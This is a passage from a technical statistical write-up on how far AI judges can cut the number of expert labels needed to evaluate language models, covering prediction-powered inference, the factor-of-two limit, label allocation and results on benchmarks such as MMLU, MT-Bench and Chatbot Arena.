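Comparing SO(π) with b is also less natural than comparing AG with b. A constant verdict has agreement b, but recalibration turns it into a grade of b for every answer, and the soft agreement of that grade is only b² + (1−b)², or 0.82 when b = 0.9. A judge with SO(π) = 0.9 can therefore save 44% of the labels, because 0.9 lies 44% of the way from this baseline to 1. The saving for any SO(π) is calculated the same way, assuming unlimited verdicts and an evaluator who uses the recalibrated grades.

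A simpler condition is enough for the limit to hold, namely that even the answers the judge grades lowest are right at least half the time (π ≥ 1/2 for every grade). The short proof for yes-or-no verdicts then still gives τ ≤ 2b, because it works for any number of groups. An evaluator can test this condition by counting how many of the lowest-graded labeled answers the experts pass.

Under this condition, finer grades can bring a judge closer to the ceiling but cannot raise it. To reach 2b, every group must have π equal to either 1/2 or 1, and a judge with only those two values needs only two verdicts, accept and reject.

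The ceiling rises gradually if some grades break the condition. Let e be the error rate of someone who sees only the grade and guesses "right" or "wrong", whichever is more likely. The same argument gives

τ ≤ 2b(1−b)/e.

Suppose b = 0.9 and the judge singles out 1% of the answers, of which only a tenth are right, while π ≥ 1/2 for the rest. Then e is 0.092 instead of 0.1, and the ceiling rises from 1.80 to 1.96. The ceiling can be far above two only if the judge identifies many answers that are probably wrong.

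### An example with three grades

Take a model with b = 0.9 and a judge whose recalibrated confidence is 0.98 on 70% of the answers, 0.78 on 20% and 0.58 on 10%. These average to 0.9, as they must. The remaining variance is

0.7 × 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.78 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 0.58 × 0.42 ≈ 0.072,

compared with 0.09 before the verdicts, so τ is about 1.24 with unlimited verdicts. The next table compares this with other uses of the same judge.

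| How the evaluator uses the verdicts | τ | 500 labels act like |
|---|---|---|
| Three recalibrated grades | 1.24 | 622 |
| Top grade accepted, the other two rejected | 1.20 | 599 |
| Top two grades accepted, the lowest rejected | 1.14 | 572 |
| Every answer accepted that is more likely right than wrong | 1.00 | 500 |

Reducing the judge's verdicts to two grades keeps most of the information if the cutoff is in the right place. The obvious cutoff, 50%, loses all of it, because every answer is more likely right than wrong and the judge would accept them all.

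Graded scores, used carelessly, can save fewer labels than the same scores rounded to yes or no. Suppose the judge is overconfident and reports 0.99, 0.95 and 0.50 for the three groups. Tuned PPI with these raw scores has a τ of 1.17, less than the best yes-or-no version, because it fits a straight line to three points that do not lie on one. In Dorner and colleagues' test on MMLU, though, graded verdicts from Llama 3.1 405B consistently saved more labels than its yes-or-no verdicts, even without recalibration.

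### From tuned PPI to all regular estimators

Unlike Theorem 5, Theorem 10 covers only tuned PPI. The proof of Theorem 5 relied on having only three unknown numbers, but with graded verdicts the unknowns include a function that gives the probability that an answer is right at each possible grade. Dorner and colleagues thought an equivalent of Theorem 5 would be extremely hard to prove in this setting.

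Semiparametric efficiency theory, the large-sample analogue of the Cramér–Rao bound, gets around this difficulty. One calculates the Cramér–Rao bound for each smooth family of distributions that has finitely many unknowns and includes the true distribution. The highest of these bounds is a floor on the variance in the original problem, because an estimator that isn't given the family can't do better than the hardest family allows. The floor applies to regular estimators, which excludes a rule that always returns 0.9, because a regular estimator's error must keep the same large-sample distribution when the true distribution shifts by an amount too small for the data to detect.

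Chen and colleagues derived the efficient estimator for AI judges, which depends on the verdicts only through the expected score given the verdict. For right-or-wrong answers, this expected score is π. They proved that the estimator has the smallest large-sample variance among estimators that are regular and asymptotically linear, meaning that their error behaves like an average of independent contributions from the observations. All the estimators they compared, including PPI and Rogan–Gladen, belong to this class. The efficient estimator has the same form for graded verdicts.

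Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, state the floor for scores and predictions of any numerical kind. For right-or-wrong answers it becomes

Var(π)/(N+n) + E[π(1−π)]/n.

This has the same structure as the floor for yes-or-no verdicts. With unlimited verdicts, the highest possible τ is 1/(1−ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between s and π.

If π ≥ 1/2 for every grade, then ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/(2b), and in large samples no regular estimator can have a τ above 2b. Unlike Theorem 5, which holds for any number of labels, this more general result is only approximate when labels are few.

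The floor also assumes that the estimator uses only the verdicts on the unlabeled answers, not the answers themselves. Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2025) point out in *Predictions as Surrogates* that the floor would be lower for an estimator that could also learn from the raw data behind the predictions, such as text or images. They regard this as impractical in most cases, because a few labels are not enough to learn from such data directly.

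### How to reach the floor

Tuned PPI reaches the floor only if π is a linear function of the verdict. Yes-or-no verdicts always meet this condition because any two points lie on a line, so tuned PPI is optimal for them. For a judge with a few grades, an evaluator can use Tenenbein's weighted average of the shares of right answers, with one group for each grade instead of two groups.

Suppose that, of 500 labeled answers, 350 have the top grade, 100 the middle one and 50 the lowest, and that the experts pass 343, 78 and 29 of them. The labels alone give an estimated pass rate of 0.900. If the grades make up 68%, 21% and 11% of all 5,000 answers, the labeled sample contains slightly too many top-grade answers. The corrected estimate is 0.68 × 0.98 + 0.21 × 0.78 + 0.11 × 0.58, or 0.894.

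With many grades, some groups would contain too few labels for this. Van der Laan and van der Laan use isotonic regression, which merges neighboring grades whenever the higher one has a lower share of right answers. In large samples, this gives the smallest variance that any nondecreasing transformation of the verdicts can achieve. It therefore reaches the floor if answers with higher grades are more likely to be right. They suggest that a straight-line recalibration may be more stable when the labeled sample is small, and show that it is equivalent to tuned PPI in large samples.

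Recalibration introduces a small bias if the evaluator uses the same labels to learn π and to correct the estimate. Van der Laan and van der Laan give versions that avoid this bias by leaving each answer out of the fit that produces its grade. Ji and colleagues split the labeled sample into three parts, learn the recalibration on one part, apply it to another, and rotate the parts. Their method reaches the floor if the learned recalibration approaches the true one as the data grow. Even if it does not, a tuning weight keeps the method from doing worse than the labels alone in large samples.

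Software can reduce the savings by limiting the weight. According to van der Laan and van der Laan, the official PPI package restricts the weight to between 0 and 1 for PPI as written here. The cautious judge with verdicts of 0.6 and 0.5 needs a weight of 10 to stretch the gap between them from 0.1 to 1. With a weight of at most 1, this perfectly informative judge would save only 19% of the labels.

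### When the ground truth is graded

If experts give graded marks instead of right-or-wrong verdicts, b is the average mark. Tuned PPI still works, and its bound τ ≤ 1/(1−ρ²) still holds, because the derivation used only variances and covariances. The factor-of-two limit does not follow from variances and covariances alone, so it may not hold for graded marks.

Suppose the true scores are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, and the judge scores every answer 0.1 too low. The average true score is 0.9 and the average verdict is 0.8. Every verdict is wrong, but the verdicts correlate perfectly with the true scores. Each labeled answer shows the same error of 0.1, so correcting for it adds no noise, and the saving in labels is limited only by the number of verdicts.

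Neither condition for right-or-wrong answers excludes this judge. The expected true score is at least 0.8 whatever the verdict, so it is always above one half. Soft agreement is no better as a test, because the recalibrated verdicts equal the true scores but have a soft agreement of only about 0.83, which is below b. Even a perfect copy of a graded score has a soft agreement below 1 with the original.

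The limit depends on each answer being scored as either right or wrong. An answer with a 90% chance of being right will still score 1 or 0, so the variance of its score is 0.9 × 0.1 however well the judge has estimated that chance. If scores are graded, an answer with an expected score of 0.9 may deserve exactly 0.9, which leaves no uncertainty for an expert to resolve.

Real judges also make errors that vary from answer to answer. If the errors are independent of the true score and have variance σ², then with unlimited verdicts

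τ = 1 + Var(s)/σ².

In the example, the standard deviation of the true scores is about 0.058. If the judge's errors average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.03, τ is 4.7. τ falls to two when the errors vary as much as the true scores.

An evaluator who converts marks into passes and fails may lose the label savings. Suppose the pass mark is 0.82, so that 90% of the answers truly pass, and the judge is again the one that always scores 0.1 too low.

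- If the evaluator applies the same pass mark to the verdicts, only 40% pass. Agreement is 50%, and τ is 1.08.
- If the evaluator keeps the judge's marks and uses them in tuned PPI, τ is 1.37.
- If the evaluator recalibrates, the labels reveal that answers pass whenever the judge gives at least 0.72. Verdicts can then replace nearly all the labels.

The efficiency floor also applies when true scores are graded, with the expected true score at each grade replacing π. Tuned PPI can be far from this floor. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that sorts 2,000 answers into three equally common grades, where the true scores vary around a different average for each grade. They set the first two averages to 1 and 2 and raised the third from 3 to 9. With the third average at 3, the averages lay on a line, and all the methods that corrected the judge's bias gave equally wide confidence intervals.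 As the third average rose, methods that estimated each grade's average separately or fitted a flexible curve gave the narrowest intervals, tuned PPI came next, and untuned PPI gave the widest. With a third average of 9 and unlimited verdicts, the formulas give a τ of 4.6 for tuned PPI and 13.7 at the floor.

The Rogan–Gladen method is harder to extend. Lee and colleagues discuss a version for rating scales, but Chen and colleagues note that the method has no direct equivalent for continuous scores unless the evaluator assumes a particular relationship between scores and verdicts.

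### The difference between two models

To tell which of two models is better, an evaluator needs only the difference between their true scores. If experts label both models' answers to the same questions, the difference between their scores on a question is d = s − s′. It is 1 if only the first model is right, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 otherwise. So d is a graded score with three values, and the factor-of-two limit does not apply to it, even if it applies to each model separately.

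Dorner and colleagues discuss this case in an appendix. The evaluator could tune PPI for each model and subtract the two estimates, but this ignores the possibility that the judge's errors on the two models cancel out. It is better to choose both weights together so that the difference has the smallest variance. The best weights are N/(N+n) times the coefficients from a linear regression of d on the two verdicts, with the sign reversed for the second model. (The formulas printed in the appendix omit a square: the denominator should contain the squared covariance of the two verdicts.)

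Joint tuning can change the result completely. One example is the earlier judge that reverses the ranking on a task with two possible answers, where every model is right wherever the judge is right. For a single model, this judge's τ is at most 1.125. But when only one of two models answers a question correctly, the judge must be wrong on that question, so it rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one. On all other questions, it gives both models the same verdict. The difference between the verdicts is therefore always exactly −d, and the correlation is perfect.

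Suppose the judge is 80% accurate, the models are 95% and 90% accurate, and the better model is right whenever the weaker one is. If the evaluator tunes each model separately, the weights are about −0.06 and −0.11, and τ for the difference is 1.14. If the evaluator tunes them together, with unlimited verdicts, both weights are −1 and the labeled sample adds no noise, so the labels are needed only to discover that the judge ranks the models in the wrong order.

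A real judge will be right about some of the disputed questions, those that only one of the models answers correctly. Let c be the share of disputed questions that it gets right. For two equally accurate models on a two-answer task, and a judge that is equally accurate whichever model is right,

τ = 1/[1 − (2c−1)²].

This is the formula for head-to-head comparisons with even win rates and symmetric errors, with c in place of agreement. The judge saves more than half the labels if c is above 85.4% or below 14.6%, and none if c is 50%. The judge's accuracy on the undisputed questions has no effect, because it accepts or rejects both models on those. A judge that answers 90% of all questions correctly could still be useless for comparing two strong models if the disputed questions are the hard ones.

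Joint tuning has a drawback for leaderboards because a model's weight depends on its opponent, so the same model gets a different estimated score in each comparison. Dorner and colleagues warn that the results may not form a consistent ranking. For example, model A could rank ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A.

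## The conditions on sampling and estimation

The limit of two also depends on how the evaluator collects labels and turns them into an estimate. Theorem 5 of Dorner and colleagues assumes that experts label a random sample, that each answer has a single verdict, that nobody knows the judge's error rates in advance, and that the estimator is unbiased. Choosing which answers to label based on their verdicts, or knowing the judge's error rates, can in theory raise the saving far above a factor of two.

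### Choosing which answers to label

When b = 0.9, the judge that reaches the ceiling of 2b accepts 800 of 1,000 answers, all of them right, and rejects 200, half of them right. In a random sample, four-fifths of the labels go to accepted answers. Those labels are all 1s, so the evaluator learns nothing new from them. Labeling only rejected answers would make five times as many labels informative and raise τ from 1.8 to 9.

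For any yes-or-no judge, suppose experts label n₁ accepted answers and n₀ rejected ones, picked at random within each group. The evaluator computes the share of right answers in each group and weights it by how common the verdict is, as in Tenenbein's estimator. With unlimited verdicts, the variance of the result is

m²σ₁²/n₁ + (1−m)²σ₀²/n₀,

where m is the share of answers the judge accepts and σ₁ = √[π₁(1−π₁)] is the standard deviation of the ground-truth scores among them. σ₀ is the same quantity for rejected answers. For a fixed total of n labels, the variance is smallest when n₁ and n₀ are in proportion to mσ₁ and (1−m)σ₀. Statisticians call this rule Neyman allocation. It gives

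τ = b(1−b) / [mσ₁ + (1−m)σ₀]².

The short proof of the 2b limit adapts easily. When 1−b ≤ AG ≤ b, both π₁ and π₀ are at least one half. For any such π, the standard deviation √[π(1−π)] is at least 1−π, because π is at least as large as 1−π. Averaged over the two groups, 1−π is the share of wrong answers, 1−b. The bracket in the formula is therefore at least 1−b, and

τ ≤ b/(1−b).

The same judge as before reaches this limit. The argument works for any number of groups, so it also covers graded verdicts if π ≥ 1/2 for every grade. But b/(1−b) grows without bound as the model improves, so for strong models the factor of two depends on the labels being a random sample.

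However, the new ceiling is fragile. The last column of the table shows a judge that makes as many errors as the best judge but accepts a tenth of the wrong answers.

| True score b | Ceiling, random labels | Ceiling, labels by verdict | Labels by verdict, a tenth of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.14 |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 4.00 | 1.88 |
| 0.90 | 1.80 | 9.00 | 2.78 |
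| 0.99 | 1.98 | 99.00 | 6.09 |

In the bottom row, τ falls from 99 to about 6 because the judge accepts one wrong answer per 1,000. That answer is in a group of 982, and the evaluator has to use most of the labels to look for others like it.

### What the evaluator must know in advance

In the worked example (b = 0.9, p = 0.9, q = 0.8), Neyman allocation assigns 60% of the labels to accepted answers, compared with 83% in a random sample. This raises τ from 1.45 to 2.0. With 4,500 further verdicts instead of an unlimited number, 500 labels are equivalent to about 941, up from 696 with random sampling.

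The best division depends on π₁ and π₀, which the labels are supposed to measure. The next table shows the loss from guessing these values wrong.

| Share of labels on accepted answers | τ |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.00 |
| 83% (random sample) | 1.45 |
| 60% (best) | 2.00 |
| 50% | 1.92 |
| 20% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.53 |

Splitting the labels evenly between accepted and rejected answers gives almost as much precision here as the best split. But an evaluator who puts 90% of the labels on rejected answers, expecting to find the errors there, gets a less precise estimate than they would without the judge.

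Evaluators can use a small pilot sample to estimate the best division of labels, but that sample is itself noisy. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Cai and Rafi that Neyman allocation based on a small pilot can be less efficient than an equal split. Lee and colleagues also use a pilot sample for the Rogan–Gladen method, which requires dividing the labels between correct and incorrect answers instead of between verdicts. Their rule assigns more labels to correct answers when the judge accepts most answers or is less reliable on correct ones.

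The ninefold saving requires even more knowledge, because the evaluator has to assume that every accepted answer is right. With the ideal judge at b = 0.9, 100 labels on rejected answers then give the same standard error as 900 random ones, one percentage point. If 2% of the accepted answers were wrong, the estimate would be 1.6 points too high, and even checking 100 accepted answers and finding them all right would not rule this out at the 95% confidence level. Showing at that level that the bias is below one point would take about 240 such labels. This brings the total to 340 labels instead of 900, a saving of a factor of 2.6.

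### Results with actively chosen labels

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) presents a version in which each answer has its own probability of going to the expensive rater. The estimator adds up the cheap ratings and corrects them wherever an expensive rating exists. It divides each correction by the answer's probability of being selected, so a correction counts ten times if the answer had a 10% chance of selection. This keeps the estimate unbiased as long as no probability is zero.

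For each kind of answer, the best sampling probability is proportional to the typical size of the cheap rater's error, up to a maximum probability of 1. For recalibrated verdicts, that size is √[π(1−π)], so the rule agrees with Neyman allocation. Angelopoulos and colleagues also count the price of the cheap ratings, which τ leaves out.

They tested the method on the win rate of GPT-4 over Claude 2.1 in Chatbot Arena, a public collection of head-to-head comparisons. To reach a typical error of five percentage points, it needed about 40% of the budget required with expensive ratings alone. This figure is weak evidence about human labels, because the expensive rating was a majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap rater was a small Gemma model trained to predict those verdicts. Most of the saving came from having a good cheap rater, since choosing answers actively was only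 slightly better than choosing them at random at the best fixed rate. The gap was similarly small on a question-answering test with human labels. A policy with access to the cheap rater's true errors often did much better, so the method was limited by how well it could predict where the rater was likely to be wrong.

An evaluator can also decide how to allocate labels before seeing any of the tested model's answers. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a weaker model answer each question ten times and sorted the questions into five groups by how much its answers varied. They then used more labels per question in the groups with more variation. This saved an average of 22.9% of the labels for the same precision, which corresponds to a τ of about 1.3. The tests included models from the GPT-5.4 series.

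The method may succeed partly because it limits how unevenly it distributes labels. The formula adds 0.75 to an estimated standard deviation that can't exceed 0.5, so no group gets more than 5/3 times as many labels per question as another, apart from rounding. Liu and colleagues also tried an older approach that weights each label by the inverse of its selection probability, but it failed to beat random sampling. When the weaker model was confident about a question and the stronger one was uncertain, the question was unlikely to be selected but got a very large weight if it was.

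Public leaderboards also choose comparisons actively, for instance by showing users two closely ranked models. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) extended PPI to votes collected this way. Their method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% in synthetic experiments. They also proved that if the judge is imperfect, a regular estimator needs some random sampling of comparisons throughout. A better judge reduces the amount needed.

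### If the judge's error rates were known

If the evaluator knew p and q for the model under test, verdicts alone would be enough. Solving the acceptance-rate equation for b, as the Rogan–Gladen estimator does, gives

b = (m + q − 1)/(p + q − 1).

In the worked example, this is (0.83 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7 = 0.9. With enough verdicts, the evaluator could measure m, and therefore b, as precisely as desired without any new labels.

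Fisher information shows how much each verdict is worth. A label carries 1/[b(1−b)] of information about b. With p and q known, a verdict carries (p+q−1)²/[m(1−m)], which equals ρ²/[b(1−b)]. Each verdict is therefore worth ρ² of a label, and for n labels and N further verdicts

τ = 1 + (N/n)ρ².

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* proves this formula for large samples. In the worked example, τ is 3.8 with 4,500 further verdicts, so the 500 labels are equivalent to about 1,900. With the same data, tuned PPI, which has to estimate the judge's errors from the labels, made them equivalent to 696.

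The rates p and q depend on both the judge and the model it grades. Dorner and colleagues argue that judge bias can differ so much between models that the evaluator has to estimate it again for each one. For example, the judge that reverses rankings is 80% accurate on a two-answer task and accepts every wrong answer from a better model. When it grades a model with a true score of 90%, its rates are p = 0.8/0.9 and q = 0. Suppose an evaluator measures those rates exactly and applies them to a second model with a true score of 95%. The judge accepts 85% of that model's answers, so the formula returns a score of 135%.

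Smaller discrepancies also distort the estimate. If the evaluator in the worked example believes that p is 0.92 when it is really 0.90, the formula gives 87.5% instead of 90%. An error of the same size in q moves the estimate by only about 0.3 points, because few of the answers are wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* likewise says that the rate of false alarms matters most for models that rarely fail.

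With 500 labels and 4,500 further verdicts, an estimator that treats p as known beats tuned PPI only if the assumed value of p is within about one percentage point of the truth. Measuring p with a standard error of one point takes 900 labels on right answers, more than the whole evaluation uses. The measurement could still be worthwhile if it applied to many later models, but the evaluator would need new labels to check this.

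### What partial knowledge is worth

Sometimes an evaluator can put only rough limits on the error rates. Suppose that in the worked example p is between 0.85 and 0.95 and q is between 0.7 and 0.9. An acceptance rate of 83% then places the true score between about 82% and 97%, without any labels. A 95% confidence interval of this width would require about 55 random labels. Rough limits can therefore replace a small evaluation, but they can't distinguish between two strong models.

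*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* combines such limits with labels. Its method, constrained maximum likelihood, finds the values of b, p and q that make the labels and verdicts most probable, with p and q restricted to chosen intervals. In the experiments, the intervals came from the labeled sample itself, so they added no outside knowledge and only kept the estimates of p and q close to the rates in that sample. This introduces some bias but reduces variance.

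On toxic comments and on safety ratings of chatbot replies, the method had up to about 9% lower mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) than the alternatives. An ordinary method would need about 10% more labels to get that reduction. A version that fits separate error rates at different levels of judge confidence had up to about 30% lower error than its best competitor. In most of the tests, this version collected more labels in the groups where labels were most uncertain, so it also dropped the random-sampling condition. Both methods helped most when labels were scarce.

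The constrained method's advantage does not last if the intervals exclude the true rates. Variance shrinks as data accumulate, but the bias from a wrong assumption remains, so an unbiased method eventually becomes more accurate.

### Biased estimators

Accepting bias can reduce error even without a judge. Suppose an evaluator has 100 labels for a model with a true score of 90%. The plain average has a standard error of three percentage points. Now suppose the evaluator guessed 88% beforehand, perhaps because the model's predecessor scored that, and reports the midpoint between the guess and the average. The mean squared error falls to that of a plain average of 277 labels, a gain of 2.8, which is above the limit of two.

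The gain depends on how close the guess is to the truth. Averaging halves the random error but adds half the error of the guess, so it helps only if the guess is within about 5.2 points of the truth. A guess of 80% would make the 100 labels worth only 33. The judge's raw average in the worked example, 83%, is also too far off and would make them worth about 62.

Whether this harms a ranking depends on how the evaluator picks the guesses. If every model gets the same guess and the same weight, the order of the estimates doesn't change. Separate guesses can reverse the order. For example, suppose the evaluator uses each predecessor's score as the guess. One model has a true score of 90% and a predecessor that scored 88%, while a rival has a true score of 93% and a predecessor that scored 80%. Estimates halfway between the model's measured score and the guess average 89% for the first and 86.5%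 for the second, so the better model ranks lower. More labels don't help unless the weight on the guess shrinks as they accumulate, which gradually removes both the bias and the advantage.

Some debiasing methods rely on a guess that is hard to recognize. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* examines a common model of pairwise verdicts in which the judge's preference depends on each answer's quality plus a bonus for features such as elaborate wording. The two can't be separated using the verdicts alone, because raising the quality of every elaborate answer by some amount and lowering the bonus by the same amount leaves the probability of every verdict unchanged. The paper confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts, where even 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about the split. The model still produces a "debiased" score because it assumes in advance that quality is unrelated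 to elaborate wording.

When that assumption is roughly true, the correction can help a lot. For five cheap judges that favored elaborate answers, it added 20 to 32 percentage points to the share of the top five answers that the method found. In a simulation where the judge had no such bias, the correction lowered this share from 86% to 79%. The paper recommends checking the assumption against a few trusted labels before applying the correction. In its tests, the check never wrongly approved a correction when it used ten or more labels. Checking whether to trust an assumption takes far fewer labels than measuring a score precisely.

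### Several judges and other information

The theorem allows one yes-or-no verdict per answer, but an evaluator can ask several judges and also use the question's subject or the answer's length. They can combine this information into one graded verdict, the probability π that an answer is right given everything the evaluator knows about it. By the test for graded verdicts, τ cannot exceed 2b with random labels if every combination of verdicts and features leaves an answer at least as likely to be right as wrong.

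A panel can break this condition even if none of its members does. Suppose three judges each have p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, as in the worked example, and their errors are independent given whether the answer is right. Answers that a single judge rejects are right 53% of the time. That falls to 39% for answers that exactly two of the three reject, and to less than 2% for answers that all three reject. With unlimited verdicts, τ rises from 1.45 for one judge to 2.33 for two and 3.49 for three.

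Real AI judges make many of the same errors. Li and colleagues had 32 models decide whether one sentence follows from another, or which of two explanations is more plausible, and compared the results with the label that most human annotators chose. Across three such tasks, the full panel's average error varied as much as that of 1.97 to 2.23 independent judges, a measure called effective votes. On a fourth task, recognizing toxic comments, a somewhat different panel of 32 had 1.68 effective votes.

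By the standard formula, k judges whose errors have an average correlation r supply k/[1 + (k−1)r] effective votes. Two effective votes from 32 judges imply a correlation of about 0.48, and at that correlation even an unlimited panel would supply at most about 2.1. If two effective votes were as useful as two independent judges, the panel would raise τ in the worked example to about 2.3. This estimate is rough because the models were labeling sentences instead of grading answers, and because effective votes do not translate exactly into saved labels.

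The choice of judges matters more than their number. Li and colleagues started from panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. The best replacements increased the variety of the panel's errors by 25% to 56% on a related measure, and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The researchers selected and scored the panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new items.

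Features of the question can save labels even without a judge. If a model is right 99% of the time in half the subjects and 81% in the other half, knowing the subject gives a τ of 1.10 when the questions to label are chosen at random and 1.49 with Neyman allocation. Knowing the subject can also show where a generally weaker judge is stronger than the model, although Dorner and colleagues found no MMLU subject where this advantage was large enough to raise τ above two.

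### When experts disagree

Experts often disagree about whether an answer is good, so a single expert's label is a noisy measure of expert opinion. Chaganty and colleagues showed that this noise caps τ even for a perfect judge. For yes-or-no labels, the cap follows from how often experts agree.

Let h be the share of experts who would pass a given answer. A label from one randomly chosen expert has variance h(1−h) around h, and no judge can predict that part, because it depends on which expert happens to give the label. Two experts disagree about the answer with probability 2h(1−h). If experts agree with one another on a share A of answers, the average noise is therefore (1−A)/2, and

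τ ≤ 2b(1−b)/(1−A).

In GDPval, experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, so the cap is about 1.72 if win rates are even. An AI judge that predicted exactly what share of experts would prefer each piece of work could still save no more than 42% of the labels. The actual automated grader would save only about 10%, so a better one could save more, but not half.

If A is no higher than b, the cap is at most 2b. The factor-of-two limit then holds for every judge, however capable, as long as the labels are a random sample. If a model's answers pass 90% of the time and two experts agree on 90% of them, no judge can achieve a τ above 1.8. An evaluator in this position would gain more from clearer grading instructions than from a stronger judge. A different labeling task can also help, as when Chaganty and colleagues had annotators correct summaries instead of rating them.

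Paying several experts to grade the same answer reduces the noise in each average grade, but it means the budget covers fewer answers. Suppose a judge explains half of the real variation in the GDPval example. With three experts per answer and the same total number of labels, the variance of the final estimate is 53% higher than with one expert per answer. Yet τ rises from 1.27 to 1.52, because it compares the judge-assisted estimate with a plain average, whose variance increases even more when fewer answers are covered. A published τ based on averaged or repeated labels can therefore look better than one based on single labels even if the evaluation is less precise for the same number of expert hours.

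## Savings measured on real benchmarks

Most published values of τ are upper limits that no evaluator has achieved. Researchers take a benchmark whose answers are all labeled, measure the correlation between verdicts and ground truth, and convert it with the formula 1/(1 − ρ²). The formula assumes unlimited verdicts and an evaluator who knows the best weight. Dorner and colleagues calculated all their plotted values this way, so an evaluator with a limited budget would save less than in their plots. The models they tested are also old, since most of the answers came from public leaderboards as they stood in 2024.

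### The original experiments

For MMLU, Dorner and colleagues used answers from the July 2024 HELM leaderboard and ran one model, Llama 3.1 405B, themselves. Each judge answered the same questions and accepted another model's answer if the two matched. With all subjects pooled, τ was below two for every pair of judge and evaluated model, except when the leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

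The theorem's condition, AG ≤ b, clearly failed for those exceptions. It also failed whenever the judge was more accurate than the model, because a judge's agreement is never below its accuracy. GPT-4 had 84% accuracy and Llama 3 70B had 79%, so the theorem places no limit on τ when GPT-4 judges Llama 3 70B, yet τ was still below two. When the judge was less accurate than the model, the condition may or may not have held, since these questions have four options. Where it held, the ceiling of 2b was well below two, at 1.68 for a model with GPT-4's accuracy.

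Pooling could hide subjects in which a judge does unusually well, so Dorner and colleagues also calculated τ for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, τ was higher in most subjects than for the whole test, but it never reached two. When the stronger models judged GPT-4, τ exceeded two in 6 subjects with Claude as the judge and in 1 with Llama. The theorem's condition fails in every subject where the judge is more accurate than GPT-4, so the theorem allowed τ to exceed two in many more subjects than it did. The subjects average only about 250 questions each, so some of the seven cases may be due to chance.

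τ rose slightly when Llama 3.1 405B, acting as judge, gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. With yes-or-no verdicts, τ had exceeded two only for Llama 2 7B. With probabilities, it rose just above two for Llama 3 70B, which was about five percentage points less accurate than the judge. It stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were slightly weaker.

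On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and human experts each chose the better of two chatbot responses. τ stayed below two for all six chatbots, though it came close for some. The theorem explains little of this result. Every comparison produces one win and one loss, so win rates average one half. With the 85% agreement cited for MT-Bench, the theorem's condition would hold only for a chatbot that won more than 85% of its comparisons or, in the mirrored version, fewer than 15%. A simpler explanation is that when win rates are even, a judge with symmetric errors needs 85.4% agreement to halve the labels, and the cited 85% is just under that.

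The way Dorner and colleagues prepared the MT-Bench data probably also raised τ. They took the majority vote when several experts had compared the same two responses, and they dropped comparisons in which the experts tied or GPT-4 declared a tie. These steps remove noise that an evaluator who pays for single expert votes still has to deal with.

The last experiment used TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The three best models on its HELM leaderboard served as judges, and τ was below two in every case, including when the strongest model, Palmyra X, judged the weakest, Llama 2 7B. That pair did not meet the condition AG ≤ b, but if Llama 2 7B got most questions wrong, the mirrored limit for hard tests may have applied instead.

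Earlier work found similar or smaller gains. According to Dorner and colleagues, the correction that Chaganty's team proposed in 2018 improved data efficiency by only about 10% with the metrics of the time, a τ of about 1.1. Several groups later applied PPI to language models' verdicts. Their gains in effective sample size were rarely above 50% and always below 100%. A 50% gain corresponds to a τ of 1.5, which saves a third of the labels.

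### Results with newer judges

Lee and colleagues tested seven newer judges, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, on human votes from Chatbot Arena. They wanted to know when the Rogan–Gladen estimator gives a more precise win rate than the human labels alone. A short calculation connects this question to the factor of two. With unlimited verdicts and randomly chosen labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimator has

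τ = ρ²/(1 − ρ²),

which is above 1 exactly when ρ² is above one half. A judge that makes this estimator worthwhile is therefore also one with which tuned PPI could save more than half the labels.

None of the seven judges reached that point. They judged comparisons between Alpaca-13B, a 2023 chatbot, and other models. The judges were strong and recent, while Alpaca was weak enough to win only about 36% of its comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to the threshold than weaker judges did. Some of the shortfall may come from disagreement among the voters. Under the cap for noisy labels, even a perfect judge could not reach a τ of two if two voters would agree on fewer than 77% of these comparisons.

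On AlpacaEval, another head-to-head test, GPT-4.1-mini passed the threshold when it judged comparisons involving GPT-4, so its verdicts could save more than half the labels for at least some win rates. The same judge had failed on Chatbot Arena. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of the task.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate τ for right-or-wrong answers. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each answer's reasoning with the final letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. The answer key supplied the ground truth. The table combines the judges' measured error rates with the models' true scores and assumes unlimited verdicts.

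| Subject and model | True score | Mistral Large: agreement | Mistral Large: τ | Gemma 4 31B: agreement | Gemma 4 31B: τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Gemma 3 | 0.738 | 0.79 | 1.22 | 0.85 | 1.63 |
| Math, Qwen 2.5 | 0.735 | 0.85 | 1.51 | 0.87 | 1.84 |
| Biology, Gemma 3 | 0.766 | 0.65 | 1.01 | 0.67 | 1.03 |
| Biology, Qwen 2.5 | 0.718 | 0.82 | 1.39 | 0.86 | 1.65 |
| Law, Gemma 3 | 0.334 | 0.47 | 1.03 | 0.67 | 1.16 |
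| Law, Qwen 2.5 | 0.308 | 0.50 | 1.04 | 0.70 | 1.25 |

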